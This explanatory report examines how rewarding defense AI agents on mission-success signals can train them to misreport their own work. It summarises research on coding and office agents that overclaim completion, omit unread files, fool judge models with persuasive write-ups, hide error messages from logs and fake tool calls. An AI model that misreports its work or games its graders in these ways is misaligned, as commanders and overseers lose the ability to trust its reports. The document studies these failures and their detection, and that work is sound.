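# Training Defense Agents on Mission-Success Signals and the Incentive to Misreport

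## Mission-success signals and how defense agents are trained

A defense agent is an AI model that plans or acts over many steps for a military user and then reports on what it did. Armed forces are starting to use such agents for planning, battle management and staff work. To improve an agent, developers can reward it during training, and the obvious reward is some measure of success, such as whether someone marks a mission complete, rates a unit ready or counts a target as destroyed. A mission-success signal is any such number or judgment used as a training reward. The agent often writes or influences the report that the signal is based on, so training can reward a good report rather than a good result. Researchers have studied this problem almost entirely in agents that write software or do office tasks, so conclusions about military agents are inferred from that work.

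### A resupply run that half fails

Suppose a brigade's supply section assigns an agent to move water and ammunition to four forward positions. The agent checks stocks, picks routes, assigns one truck to each position and sends the orders. Two positions return delivery receipts. The third truck turns back at a damaged bridge, and its driver sends a message saying so. The fourth truck's tracker stops transmitting a few kilometers short of the destination, and no receipt arrives. The agent must now write an account for the brigade staff, who will use it to decide what to send the next morning.

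The core of this invented agent is a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The software around the model turns it into an agent by giving it a goal and a list of tools, such as a stock database and a messaging system. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries out the request and adds the result to the text. This cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer. The accumulated text forms a log, which here holds two receipts, a driver's message and a tracker record that ends early. The final answer is the agent's report of what it did, what resulted and how sure it is.

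Developers have two main ways to make such a model better at its job. One is fine-tuning, which often means training an existing model on additional text that represents a particular field, according to *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024). The training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it is more likely to produce text like the examples. If a developer fine-tuned the supply agent on a thousand well-written logistics reports, for example, it would learn to write in a similar style.

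Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples to copy. The agent attempts a task many times, usually in a simulation, and a grader, which can be a person, a program or another model, gives each attempt a numerical reward. Training then makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome reward depends only on how the grader thinks the task ended, regardless of what the agent did along the way. For the resupply run, it might be 1 if the grader judges the run complete and 0 if not.

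The score then depends largely on what the grader looks at. A program that counts signed receipts would give this run 0. An officer who reads only the agent's report would also give it 0 if the report describes two missing deliveries, but might well give it 1 if the report reads "resupply complete."

### Mistakes, unsupported claims and lies

Suppose the agent reports that the fourth position has its supplies when it has none. The simplest explanation is a mistake. A clerk may have entered a receipt against the wrong truck, so the agent's records wrongly showed that the supplies had arrived. Better data would have prevented the error.

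A claim is unsupported when nothing in the log justifies it. For example, the agent might write that the truck arrived even though no receipt exists and the tracker went silent. The truck might have got through, which would make the claim true by luck, but the staff would still have had no good reason to rely on it.

A false report is a knowing lie only if the model represents the delivery as failed and writes that it succeeded in order to make the staff believe so. To establish this, an investigator needs evidence about the model's internal states or reasoning, which comparing the log with the report cannot provide.

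A misreport is any report, intentional or not, that the agent's own records contradict or do not support. An overclaim is a misreport that states more work or more success than took place. The argument about mission-success signals does not require intent to deceive, because reinforcement learning makes rewarded text more probable whether or not the model has anything like a belief about the events it reports. Unsupported claims are also easier to test for than intent, since an investigator can compare the report with the log. Intent still matters because a model that deceives knowingly might also work around the checks that catch careless claims.

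### Agents and models in military use

President Trump gave the Department of Defense the name Department of War by executive order in 2025, although a formal change also requires an act of Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). On November 13, 2026, the department renamed the office that leads its AI work, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), as the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The change follows a September order that federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." The new name marks no technical milestone, and existing programs continue under it.

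In a strategy memo of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) set up seven "pace-setting projects," several of which concern agents. Agent Network is to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Enterprise Agents covers office work, and GenAI.mil gives commercial models to some three million civilian and military personnel. Ender's Foundry builds simulations, which would be the most natural place for reinforcement learning, though the memo does not assign it that role.

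The Department of War's launch announcement for Agent Network, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The project builds on command software from Palantir, the company behind the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, and on tools from a smaller firm, Lumbra. The agents do not select or strike targets on their own. The department commits to rigorous testing, but the announcement does not explain how the agents are trained or what they are rewarded for.

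Accounts of agents on GenAI.mil conflict. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the portal first offered Google's Gemini, then added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on August 31, 2026. A month earlier, members of the GenAI.mil task force had taught Pacific Fleet sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents. But in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an official says that the portal has no programming interface and that "I can't build agents" there. The two accounts may concern different users or permissions. They suggest that agents on the portal were at an early stage in the autumn of 2026, at least for ordinary staff.

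Models already write reports about things other than their own actions. Fortune (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, on having a model draft a mandatory report to Congress in five hours instead of 200 hours of staff time. The model summarizes papers that someone has loaded, so a wrong draft would be a familiar case of inaccurate summary, not the problem in the resupply case.

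Most of these tools run on commercial models trained for the general market. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to develop military prototypes. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that by May 2026 the Pentagon had cleared the AI of eight companies for networks that handle secret data. The department has since been replacing Anthropic's models after a dispute over limits on their use, and Michael said in September that the move was about 90% complete. If a vendor's training has made a model prone to misreport, that tendency can carry over into military software, even if no one in the military ever rewards the model for anything. Outsiders can't easily tell how far it does, because the government versions may differ from the public ones.

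Pete Walker, a retired Navy commander at the defense firm IntelliGenesis, argues in Washington Technology's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026) that the large commercial models often tell users what they want to hear because they are designed to encourage conversation. Walker's firm is developing an alternative, so he has an interest in criticizing these models. He is also describing flattery in conversation, which is different from misreporting work.

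### How developers train models for military use

The Pentagon may soon go beyond using commercial models. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that it planned to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models could be used on such data but not trained on it. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that training would take place in accredited data centers, that the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and that tests on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, would come first. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* names OpenAI and xAI as the likely partners.

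The classified material would include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. A model that learns from past assessments will tend to reproduce their patterns, including any tendency toward optimism. But that is imitation learning, and neither account of the plan mentions a reward.

Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports obtaining a Pentagon contract document that calls for a custom version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI says it rejected the language and that the final contract omits it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The clause concerns how often the model declines requests and does not address the accuracy of its reports.

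The military models with published training methods learned from documents. To build a model that understands Army vocabulary, Ruiz and Sell at the Army's Research and Analysis Center developed three generations of TRACLM from more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications. For the third generation, they had another model turn the publications into about 500,000 question-and-answer pairs, which they mixed with about 300,000 general ones. A model also checked the quality of each pair, and the program discarded a passage after ten failed attempts.

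EdgeRunner 20B, from the company EdgeRunner AI, follows the same approach at a larger scale. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*, fine-tuned a small open model from OpenAI on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. They wanted a model that soldiers could run on a laptop without a network connection. It matched or beat the much larger GPT-5 on most of their military question sets, although some of the ties rest on small samples. The cyber operations set, for example, has only 142 questions. EdgeRunner's error on it at the medium reasoning setting was 39% higher than GPT-5's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

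FitzGerald and colleagues describe their objective as "knowledge injection." Their training includes no missions and no reward for completing one. A separate model grades the free-form answers in tests of the finished model, but they don't use those grades for training.

Smack Technologies comes closest to training a defense agent by trial and error. Two former Marine special operators, Andy Markoff and Clint Alanis, founded the company. It raised $32 million in early 2026 and works with the Marine Corps, the Navy and the Air Force. Military Times (2026) describes its main product, Omega, as planning software that supports commanders from long-range planning of strikes to decisions in the moment.

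In Cerebral Valley's *Smack is Building the First Defense AI Lab for Decision Dominance*, Markoff explains how Smack trains its model. The company interviews people with operational experience and combines what it learns with physical models of a conflict between major powers to produce a scenario. Experts then watch the simulated battle frame by frame and mark whatever would never happen. Smack corrects the scenario until they are satisfied, generates thousands of variations, and trains its model in them with reinforcement learning.

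On this account, the experts' feedback goes into the simulated world. Markoff does not say what determines the model's reward. A simulator contains the true state of every aircraft and target. If the reward comes from that state, the model would gain nothing by falsely claiming success, and the main danger would be a simulator that represents war inaccurately. If the reward comes from someone's assessment of the model's own report, Smack would face the same difficulty as the officer in the resupply case. A reward based on the simulator's state is more likely, since Markoff describes the output as a set of options for a commander to choose from, but this is a guess.

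None of these memos, announcements, papers and interviews shows an agent whose reward depends on a readiness rating, a completion report or a damage estimate. Such training may still exist, since the January strategy has classified annexes and Smack's training environment is proprietary. The question is therefore whether training would favor accurate reports or favorable ones if a developer rewarded a defense agent on one of these signals.

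### Incentives and oversight inside the Pentagon

The January strategy gives project teams some reason to move in that direction. It directs the CDAO to establish "mission impact metrics" for its AI projects and makes those metrics and usage figures the main basis for future funding decisions. The metrics are used to evaluate projects, and a project's budget is not a training reward, but a team whose funding depends on a mission-impact metric would have a motive to train its agent on the same metric. This is an inference from the incentives, and there is no public sign that a team has done so.

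The same memo puts speed above caution. It says the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the match between what a system does and what its makers intend), and it creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. It also calls for benchmarks of "model objectivity" as a main criterion for buying models. The provision's stated target is ideological tuning, but a requirement for truthful answers could in principle also cover an agent's reports on its own work.

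If anyone checks what a military agent's reward depends on, it would probably be the Pentagon's responsible-AI staff. CDAO officials say the Responsible AI Division's task is to build trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, while also reducing policy and regulatory barriers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this work in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of October 14, 2026. GAO put the number of AI uses across the department at 378 as of February 2026 and identified problems with collaboration and staffing. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that CDAO had filled three of its 10 authorized responsible-AI positions by that month.

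*Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the audit, also reports that the council coordinating responsible-AI work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the department's implementation plan were still incomplete, and the CDAO was unlikely to fill its vacancies during a restructuring. The department agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, which are to give the council a charter and to address the staffing shortage. Neither recommendation covers how developers reward agents in training.

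Outsiders also have less information than they did a year ago. After the office was renamed in November, its redesigned website listed only its head and the principal deputy, and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm to Vincent who was running the Maven program.

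## How a reward for success reaches the report

Training favors a false report when it earns more reward than an accurate one would have. This can happen because the grader accepts what the agent writes, or because the agent influences which evidence the grader sees. Training can also produce false reports when the grader never makes a mistake. If every training mission is easy enough to succeed, the agent can learn to write "complete" at the end of a run without learning to check whether that is true.

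### One training step

Many developers train models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a larger change the further the advantage is from zero. Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which rescales the advantages but keeps their order.

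Take eight simulated attempts at the resupply run, with a reward of 1 or 0 as before.

| Attempts | Result | Report | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Delivered | Success | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Failed | Success (false, but accepted) | 1 | +0.5 |
| 4 | Failed | Failure | 0 | −0.5 |

Four of the eight attempts earn a reward of 1, so the average reward is 0.5. Training reinforces the false claims as much as the real deliveries and makes the honest failure reports less likely.

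The advantage usually applies to the whole attempt, from the first stock query to the last sentence of the report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, point out that a single reward at the end of a run can therefore reinforce intermediate behavior that nobody checked. When a run is falsely reported as a success, training reinforces the false sentence along with the failed route planning.

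Repeating the step makes false claims more common. If the agent eventually claims success after every failure and the grader accepts every claim, all eight attempts receive a reward of 1 and every advantage is 0. The reward then does nothing to make the reports accurate again.

### Graders that trust the report

Officers can't grade the many thousands of attempts that training may require, so developers often use a second language model as a judge. Checking the real outcome may be slow or expensive, and in a live system it may do damage. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent, where testing the outcome could mean issuing a real refund.

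Their main concern is a polished account of a failed action, such as a confirmation message sent after a booking returned an error. They used a small language model to judge runs in a customer-service simulator whose database held the true outcome. The judge passed 17.3% of the failed runs with generic grading instructions and 11.5% with instructions refined against runs of known outcome. The difference was three runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. With both sets of instructions, the judge passed failures that training could have reinforced.

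*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested the effect of the agent's words alone by rewriting agents' reasoning on web tasks while leaving their actions and observations unchanged. Judges then passed more of the failed runs, especially when the new text invented signs of progress rather than just sounding better. Different instructions and more computing time for the judges reduced the effect but did not remove it.

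*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found no such effect from ordinary messages by coding agents in an experiment with 21 agent configurations and 100 software issues. Judges assessed each proposed code change alone, with the agent's own closing message, or with a message the same agent had written about a different issue. Among changes that failed their tests, adding the agent's own message shifted the acceptance rate by −1.5 to +0.6 percentage points, depending on the judge. None of these differences was statistically significant.

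The two results are compatible because the rewritten reasoning was meant to mislead, while the coding agents' messages came from ordinary work, and nobody had trained the agents to persuade those particular judges. Training against a judge could still produce misleading text. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a related case, in which a loop revised an agent according to a judge's scores. One revision raised the score through wording alone, without changing the agent's precision at finding defects.

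Ryan Greenblatt reports similar behavior in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. He describes write-ups that convinced reviewing models that failed work had succeeded, occasionally even when the reviewer was told to look for such cheating. Greenblatt mainly blames the way developers grade tasks that are hard to check. He tentatively suggests that training rewarded agents for skipping parts where failure would be obvious and for not mentioning the omission. This is one user's experience, mostly with two Anthropic models on unusually difficult work, but OpenAI gives a similar explanation in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), saying that models may learn to trick fallible graders because doing so successfully earns a high reward.

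All of this evidence comes from software, web and office tasks. A defense agent's account of a staff exercise would often be harder to check than a code change, since a judge can't run tests on an operations summary. If the grader relies on the summary, the incentive to misreport is therefore likely to be at least as strong for defense agents.

### Graders that see only part of the evidence

A grader that ignores the agent's report can still overestimate the result if the agent can influence the grader's other evidence. Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the grading without doing the intended task. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish exploiting a judge's blind spots from interfering with the logs, tests and observation channels that the judge depends on.

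*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) formalizes what happens when people judge an agent from partial evidence. The true return of a run, G, is the total reward for what actually happened. The evaluator sees only part of the run and forms a belief about which events could have produced those observations. G_obs is the average return under that belief, or how good the run looks to the evaluator. The overestimation error is max(0, G_obs − G), and the underestimation error is max(0, G − G_obs).

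Suppose each delivery in the resupply run is worth 1 and the fourth truck never arrived, so G = 2. The evaluator reads an operations log that the agent maintains. If the agent files every message, the evaluator knows that the third truck turned back and might give the fourth a 50% chance of having arrived. G_obs is then 2.5, and the overestimation error is 0.5. If the agent files only the two receipts and the evaluator gives each of the other two trucks an 80% chance of having arrived, G_obs is 3.6 and the error rises to 1.6, even though the agent made no more deliveries.

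Training on such judgments maximizes the average of G_obs instead of the average of G. Lang and colleagues define two undesirable results, both relative to an agent that is truly optimal:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the average overestimation error is higher, and the agent's performance looks better to the evaluator.
- **Overjustification:** the average underestimation error is lower, but the agent's true performance is worse. For example, a resupply agent might hold its trucks at each position to photograph every crate while the next convoy waits.

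Their theorem compares an agent that maximizes how well it appears to perform (average G_obs) with an agent that maximizes how well it actually performs (average G), where neither does both. Relative to the second agent, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The first agent looks better but performs worse, so the gap between its average G_obs and its average G must be larger. This gap equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error, so it can be larger only if overestimation is higher or underestimation is lower.

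The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. The evaluator compares pairs of runs and is more likely to prefer the one it believes had the higher return, with the probability given by a standard formula. Developers have unlimited comparisons and treat them as if the evaluator had seen everything. The evaluator doesn't know exactly how the agent behaves. An ideal reasoner who did know would discount a sparse log by the right amount, so its average estimate of the return would equal the average true return.

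Lang and colleagues also leave out agents that report the outcome directly to the evaluator. Their theorem can cover an agent that keeps the driver's message out of the log, but not one that writes "resupply complete." A written claim probably gives an agent more control over the evaluator's belief than a missing log entry does, so one would expect a similar incentive, though the theorem does not prove it.

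The strength of the incentive depends on how suspicious the evaluator is. In a simulated example, Lang and colleagues trained an agent to install software and gave it the option of hiding error messages from the log. The agent learned to hide them when the evaluator thought hiding was unlikely. It switched to normal logging when the evaluator was suspicious enough of a log with missing messages, at the point the theory predicted.

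Some developers deliberately let agents select the evidence used to grade them. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes SmartSnap, a method that trains agents to finish a task and to capture visual evidence of it. A lightweight judge then examines those snapshots instead of the full run. This makes grading easier, but the snapshots may omit the moment when something went wrong.

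Agents have also faked evidence. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to beat a test. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 showed clear signs of faked tool calls.

### Training missions that never fail

Even a perfectly accurate grader can't teach an agent to report failure if the training missions never fail. In a resupply simulator where every bridge is intact and every truck arrives, an agent that checks the receipts before writing "complete" earns the full reward, but so does an agent that writes "complete" as soon as it has sent the last order. Their reports differ only when a truck turns back, which may not happen until the agents are in real use.

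Wang and colleagues describe the general problem as a grader giving different behaviors the same score. A flawed grader might, for example, score a valid proof and a fabricated argument equally. The grader in the easy simulator has no flaw, because both agents did deliver the supplies. But the training missions include no case that would distinguish accurate reporting from automatic claims of success.

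Smyth and colleagues offer this as one of two possible explanations for the overclaims they measured in coding agents. They call it goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it elsewhere. The other is specification gaming, in which the model satisfies the grader's signal for completion without completing the work. They did not test which explanation is correct, and an overclaim in deployment may look the same either way.

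A better grader would help if specification gaming causes the misreporting, but not if the cause is that the missions are too easy. In that case, developers would have to add missions that the agent can't complete. OpenAI did this when training GPT-5, with tasks such as coding without the necessary network access and searching with broken tools. It also rewarded the model for admitting that it could not finish. Because OpenAI made both changes at once, we can't tell from the results which explanation was right.

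Combat simulations probably include many failed missions, since commanders want to rehearse difficult ones. The risk of misreporting may be greater in routine staff work, where nearly every training example could end in success.

### When a false claim pays

When a mission has failed, a simple calculation shows whether the reward favors admitting it. Suppose that an accepted claim of success earns 1 and an honest failure report earns h. The grader catches a false claim with probability d and then deducts a penalty L. The false claim earns 1 with probability 1 − d and −L with probability d, so its expected reward is (1 − d) − dL. It pays to make the false claim when

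(1 − d) − dL > h, or equivalently d < (1 − h) / (1 + L).

| Penalty for a caught false claim (L) | Reward for an honest failure report (h) | A false claim pays when |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | d is below 1 |
| 1 | 0 | d is below 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.3 | d is below 0.35 |

If false claims carry no penalty and honesty earns no credit, an agent still has a small incentive to make false claims even when the grader catches 99% of them. Developers can raise the detection rate, d, by checking reports against independent evidence, but an agent that controls the evidence can lower it.

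A larger penalty also helps, but graders sometimes reject true claims. With L = 4, a false claim has a positive expected reward only when d is below 0.2. But if the same grader wrongly rejects one true claim in ten, a true claim of success earns 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average. If h is above 0.5, an agent might then do better by reporting failure after a success.

Raising h can reward giving up. Consider an agent that has a 10% chance of completing a mission and reports honestly either way. If h = 0, trying is worth 0.1 and giving up at once is worth 0. If h = 0.3, trying is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37 and giving up is worth 0.3, so the gain from trying shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07. If the developer also deducted 0.08 for a long run to save computing time, the agent would earn more by giving up.

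Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a comparison of this kind in real training runs. In one task, a model had to say whether a Python function was correct. The answer "correct" earned a reward of b without any check. The answer "buggy" earned r if the model also gave an input on which the function failed, which it managed with probability p. On a buggy function, the false answer therefore earned b for certain and the honest answer earned pr on average. The simple prediction is that the model stays honest when pr is greater than b.

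A run counted as collapsed if it ended with at most 20% honest answers. No run with pr above b collapsed in any of the seven conditions, which also included logic puzzles and grade-school math. In six of the conditions, runs far enough below that threshold collapsed. Some runs slightly below it recovered because training improved the model's success rate before false answers had replaced the honest attempts.

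Training on correct functions reinforced the answer "correct," which also made the model more likely to give that answer about buggy functions. In code runs slightly above the threshold, honesty fell nearly to zero before it began to recover. If defense agents behave the same way, real successes could make false claims more common early in training, even when honesty brings slightly more reward.

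Bottman and Oblomkov also found that developers can set the reward for the honest answer too high. When pr was three times b, two code models labeled only 45% and 52% of the correct functions as correct after 100 training steps, down from 80% and 74%. By analogy, a very large h could teach a defense agent to report failure after successful missions.

### Rewards that ignore the report

The main objection to this account is that developers can compute the reward without using anything the agent writes, for example from a simulator record that the agent can't alter. In the eight-attempt example, the two deliveries would earn 1 and the six failures 0. The average would be 0.25, so the false claims and the honest failure reports would all have an advantage of −0.25.

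The objection is correct that a reward based on the simulator's true state creates no direct push toward false reports, which is a good reason to use one where a simulator exists. But because such a reward doesn't depend on the report, it does nothing to keep the report accurate either.

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained the same small language model on an arithmetic puzzle in 20 separate runs, rewarding only correct solutions. Before this training, the model had learned from examples to admit failure, and it did so in about 68% of failed attempts. Afterward, that rate ranged from 26% to 90% across runs, while the share of solved puzzles stayed between 34% and 49%. Ten runs finished above the starting rate and ten below it, as one would expect if the reward did not push in either direction.

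Tiny differences in training could change the outcome. In the most variable of several tests, ten runs continued from the same saved midpoint, differing only in random sampling, and ended with admission rates from 11% to 88%. Use of a neutral phrase, "Thanks for the question," varied just as widely when nothing in the prompt determined whether it should appear, but when the prompt included an explicit cue, 19 of 20 runs followed it perfectly. Admission rates varied much less in smaller experiments with some other model families.

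Training may still discourage honesty indirectly. When a group contains both successes and failures, an honest failure report always belongs to an attempt with a below-average reward, so training makes its words less likely. Feng and colleagues confirmed this in all 517 such groups they examined. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding the report from this effect raised admissions of failure by 19 percentage points on average. Three larger follow-ups, with 15 to 20 pairs each, found no clear change in the average.

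Later military training with a reward based on simulator truth also might not remove a habit of misreporting that a model learned in a vendor's training. OpenAI says models may learn deception from the text used in their initial training as well as from later reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues penalized models for drifting from the starting model on failed attempts, which made admissions more consistent across runs. The same penalty would presumably also preserve a starting model's tendency to overclaim.

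Reports can also matter outside the training reward, because developers may train several versions of an agent and choose the one that users prefer. If staff officers prefer confident accounts of success, that choice favors agents that give such accounts. The puzzle experiments suggest that the versions could differ a great deal in their reporting, since models with similar solve rates differed more than threefold in how often they admitted failure.

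## How often current agents misreport their own work

Several research teams have measured misreporting by comparing agents' reports with logs of what the agents did. They found misreporting in anywhere from none to nearly all of the runs, depending on the model, the task and which runs they counted. The agents all did coding, office work or personal errands, and none was a defense agent.

### Reports from everyday coding work

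Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied logs that developers had made public from 20,574 sessions with coding agents on 1,639 projects. A language model searched the logs for places where a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded findings that the conversation did not support, which left 16,118 episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

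In 22.58% of the episodes where a developer objected, the agent had misreported the status of its own work, typically by claiming success too early. This is a share of objections, not of sessions or reports, so it doesn't measure how often an average report is wrong. It excludes false claims that developers missed and problems they fixed without comment.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share of objections that concerned misreporting rose, but objections became rarer per developer message, so misreporting may not have become more common in absolute terms. The rise in share was not statistically significant within code editors alone or within command-line tools alone. Part of it may come from the growing number of command-line sessions, where misreports made up 26.66% of episodes, compared with 20.36% in editors.

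Estimating how often ordinary reports are wrong requires a sample that doesn't depend on complaints. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) drew 500 random sessions from one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues used. They took one report per session where possible and kept 435. One author compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another checked the result.

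Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradict or do not support, and 100 contained more than one. This definition is close to this report's definition of a misreport, but it also covers unsupported explanations of technical problems.

A report counts toward the 37.24% even if most of it is accurate, and each report contained about six checkable claims. But the annotators could not settle every claim from the records, so they may have missed some false ones. The developers were volunteers and early adopters working on public projects, and the rate may differ on companies' private projects.

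Yang and colleagues used a separate set of cases to classify agents' false claims. In each case, a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated success. Others misdescribed an observation (13.3%), gave a faulty technical explanation (12.4%) or credited evidence to the wrong thing (8.3%), with some claims in more than one group. These shares cover only errors that users noticed. A user who tries a broken feature will quickly discover an overstated success but may never discover a wrong count.

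Many of these false claims accompanied real work. One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to the wrong copy of the project and wrote "Done." Another reported that a new fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check was for the older version. A resupply agent could make the same kind of error by citing yesterday's receipt as proof of today's delivery.

### Automatic detection of false claims

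Yang and colleagues also built a detector, FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report and compare each with the records that preceded the report. They instructed it to look for the kinds of error found in the admitted cases. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material with a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims.

| Measure, on 2,356 claims from 409 reports | FaithDetector | Simple request |
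|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

An F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithDetector still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight. Its score may also be somewhat too high, since Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations could share errors with the detector.

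Some of the disagreements are about how much inference to allow. One agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The annotators accepted this because the command normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had checked for the file afterward. A military user would similarly have to decide whether a dispatched truck with a working tracker counts as a delivery. Developers might also want to use such a detector as a training reward, but an agent could then learn to evade it.

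### Reviews that agents left unfinished

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, published in September 2026, to test whether agents admit leaving work undone when they could have finished it. Every agent gets the same five tasks, which allows comparisons that logs from real projects don't. In each task, the agent is asked to write a one-page brief based on 100 to 519 files and to say how it scoped its review. The tasks are to audit the security of a billing service, review a cloud infrastructure setup, decide whether payment software is ready for release, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, and plan a software team's next few weeks.

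The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. A file counted as read if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left files unread in 774 runs, or 67.9%. A judge model then compared the agent's report from each of those runs with the list of unread files.

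| Result | What the report said about coverage | Runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files read | Not judged | 366 | — |
| Explicit overclaim | Falsely claimed a full review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Omission | Did not disclose the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admission | Disclosed the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call explicit overclaims and omissions "misleading." They occurred in 80.4% of incomplete runs and about 55% of all runs. Among incomplete runs, the rate ranged from 59.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

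Claude Sonnet 5 made an explicit overclaim when it opened one of 240 proof files and wrote that it had read them all in full. Omissions are harder to classify. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payment software, but it had not opened 85 of them. Such a report may contain no false sentence, so the 52.8% is a better estimate of overclaiming than the 80.4%. The omission still matters because the user had asked about the scope of the review. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, admitted to the user that 113 unread proofs were the main gap in its account.

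The judge's decisions were fairly stable. When it repeated each one eight times, all eight agreed in 91.1% of runs. Most disagreements were about whether a report was an overclaim or an omission.

Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each task to see whether the unread files mattered. For example, the billing service stored full card numbers, and the cloud setup had a fraud alarm whose automatic response was switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects they should have found, compared with 32.4% for agents that read every file.

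Agents missed defects mainly in material they had not read. They reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines, but only 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed the most defects, 76.8%, but their users knew that someone still had to check the rest. An officer could therefore be safer with an agent that misses more defects but admits its review was incomplete than with one that misses fewer but hides the gaps.

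These rates apply to long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaims. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. Five tasks can't represent agent work in general, but they are more like checking a stack of maintenance records or intelligence summaries than like most coding.

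### What delegation changed

Many agents can hand parts of a job to subagents, which are separate model runs that report back to the main agent. Smyth and colleagues tested the effect of using subagents in another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models. They required subagents in half of the runs and prohibited them in the other half.

| Result | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
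| Runs that left files unread | 57.0% | 32.5% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation reduced the total number of misleading reports because agents finished more of the work. But when a review remained incomplete, agents were less likely to disclose it in their reports. This drop in disclosure came from the Claude models. The GPT models misled in more than 90% of their incomplete runs, with or without delegation.

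A main agent may simply pass on a subagent's claim that it read everything. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 system card (the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks) that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them." Alternatively, the runs that stayed incomplete despite delegation may have been unusual in some other way, since the two groups of incomplete runs are not directly comparable. A defense system that passes reports through several agents could also relay unverified claims, and a commander would be further from the original records.

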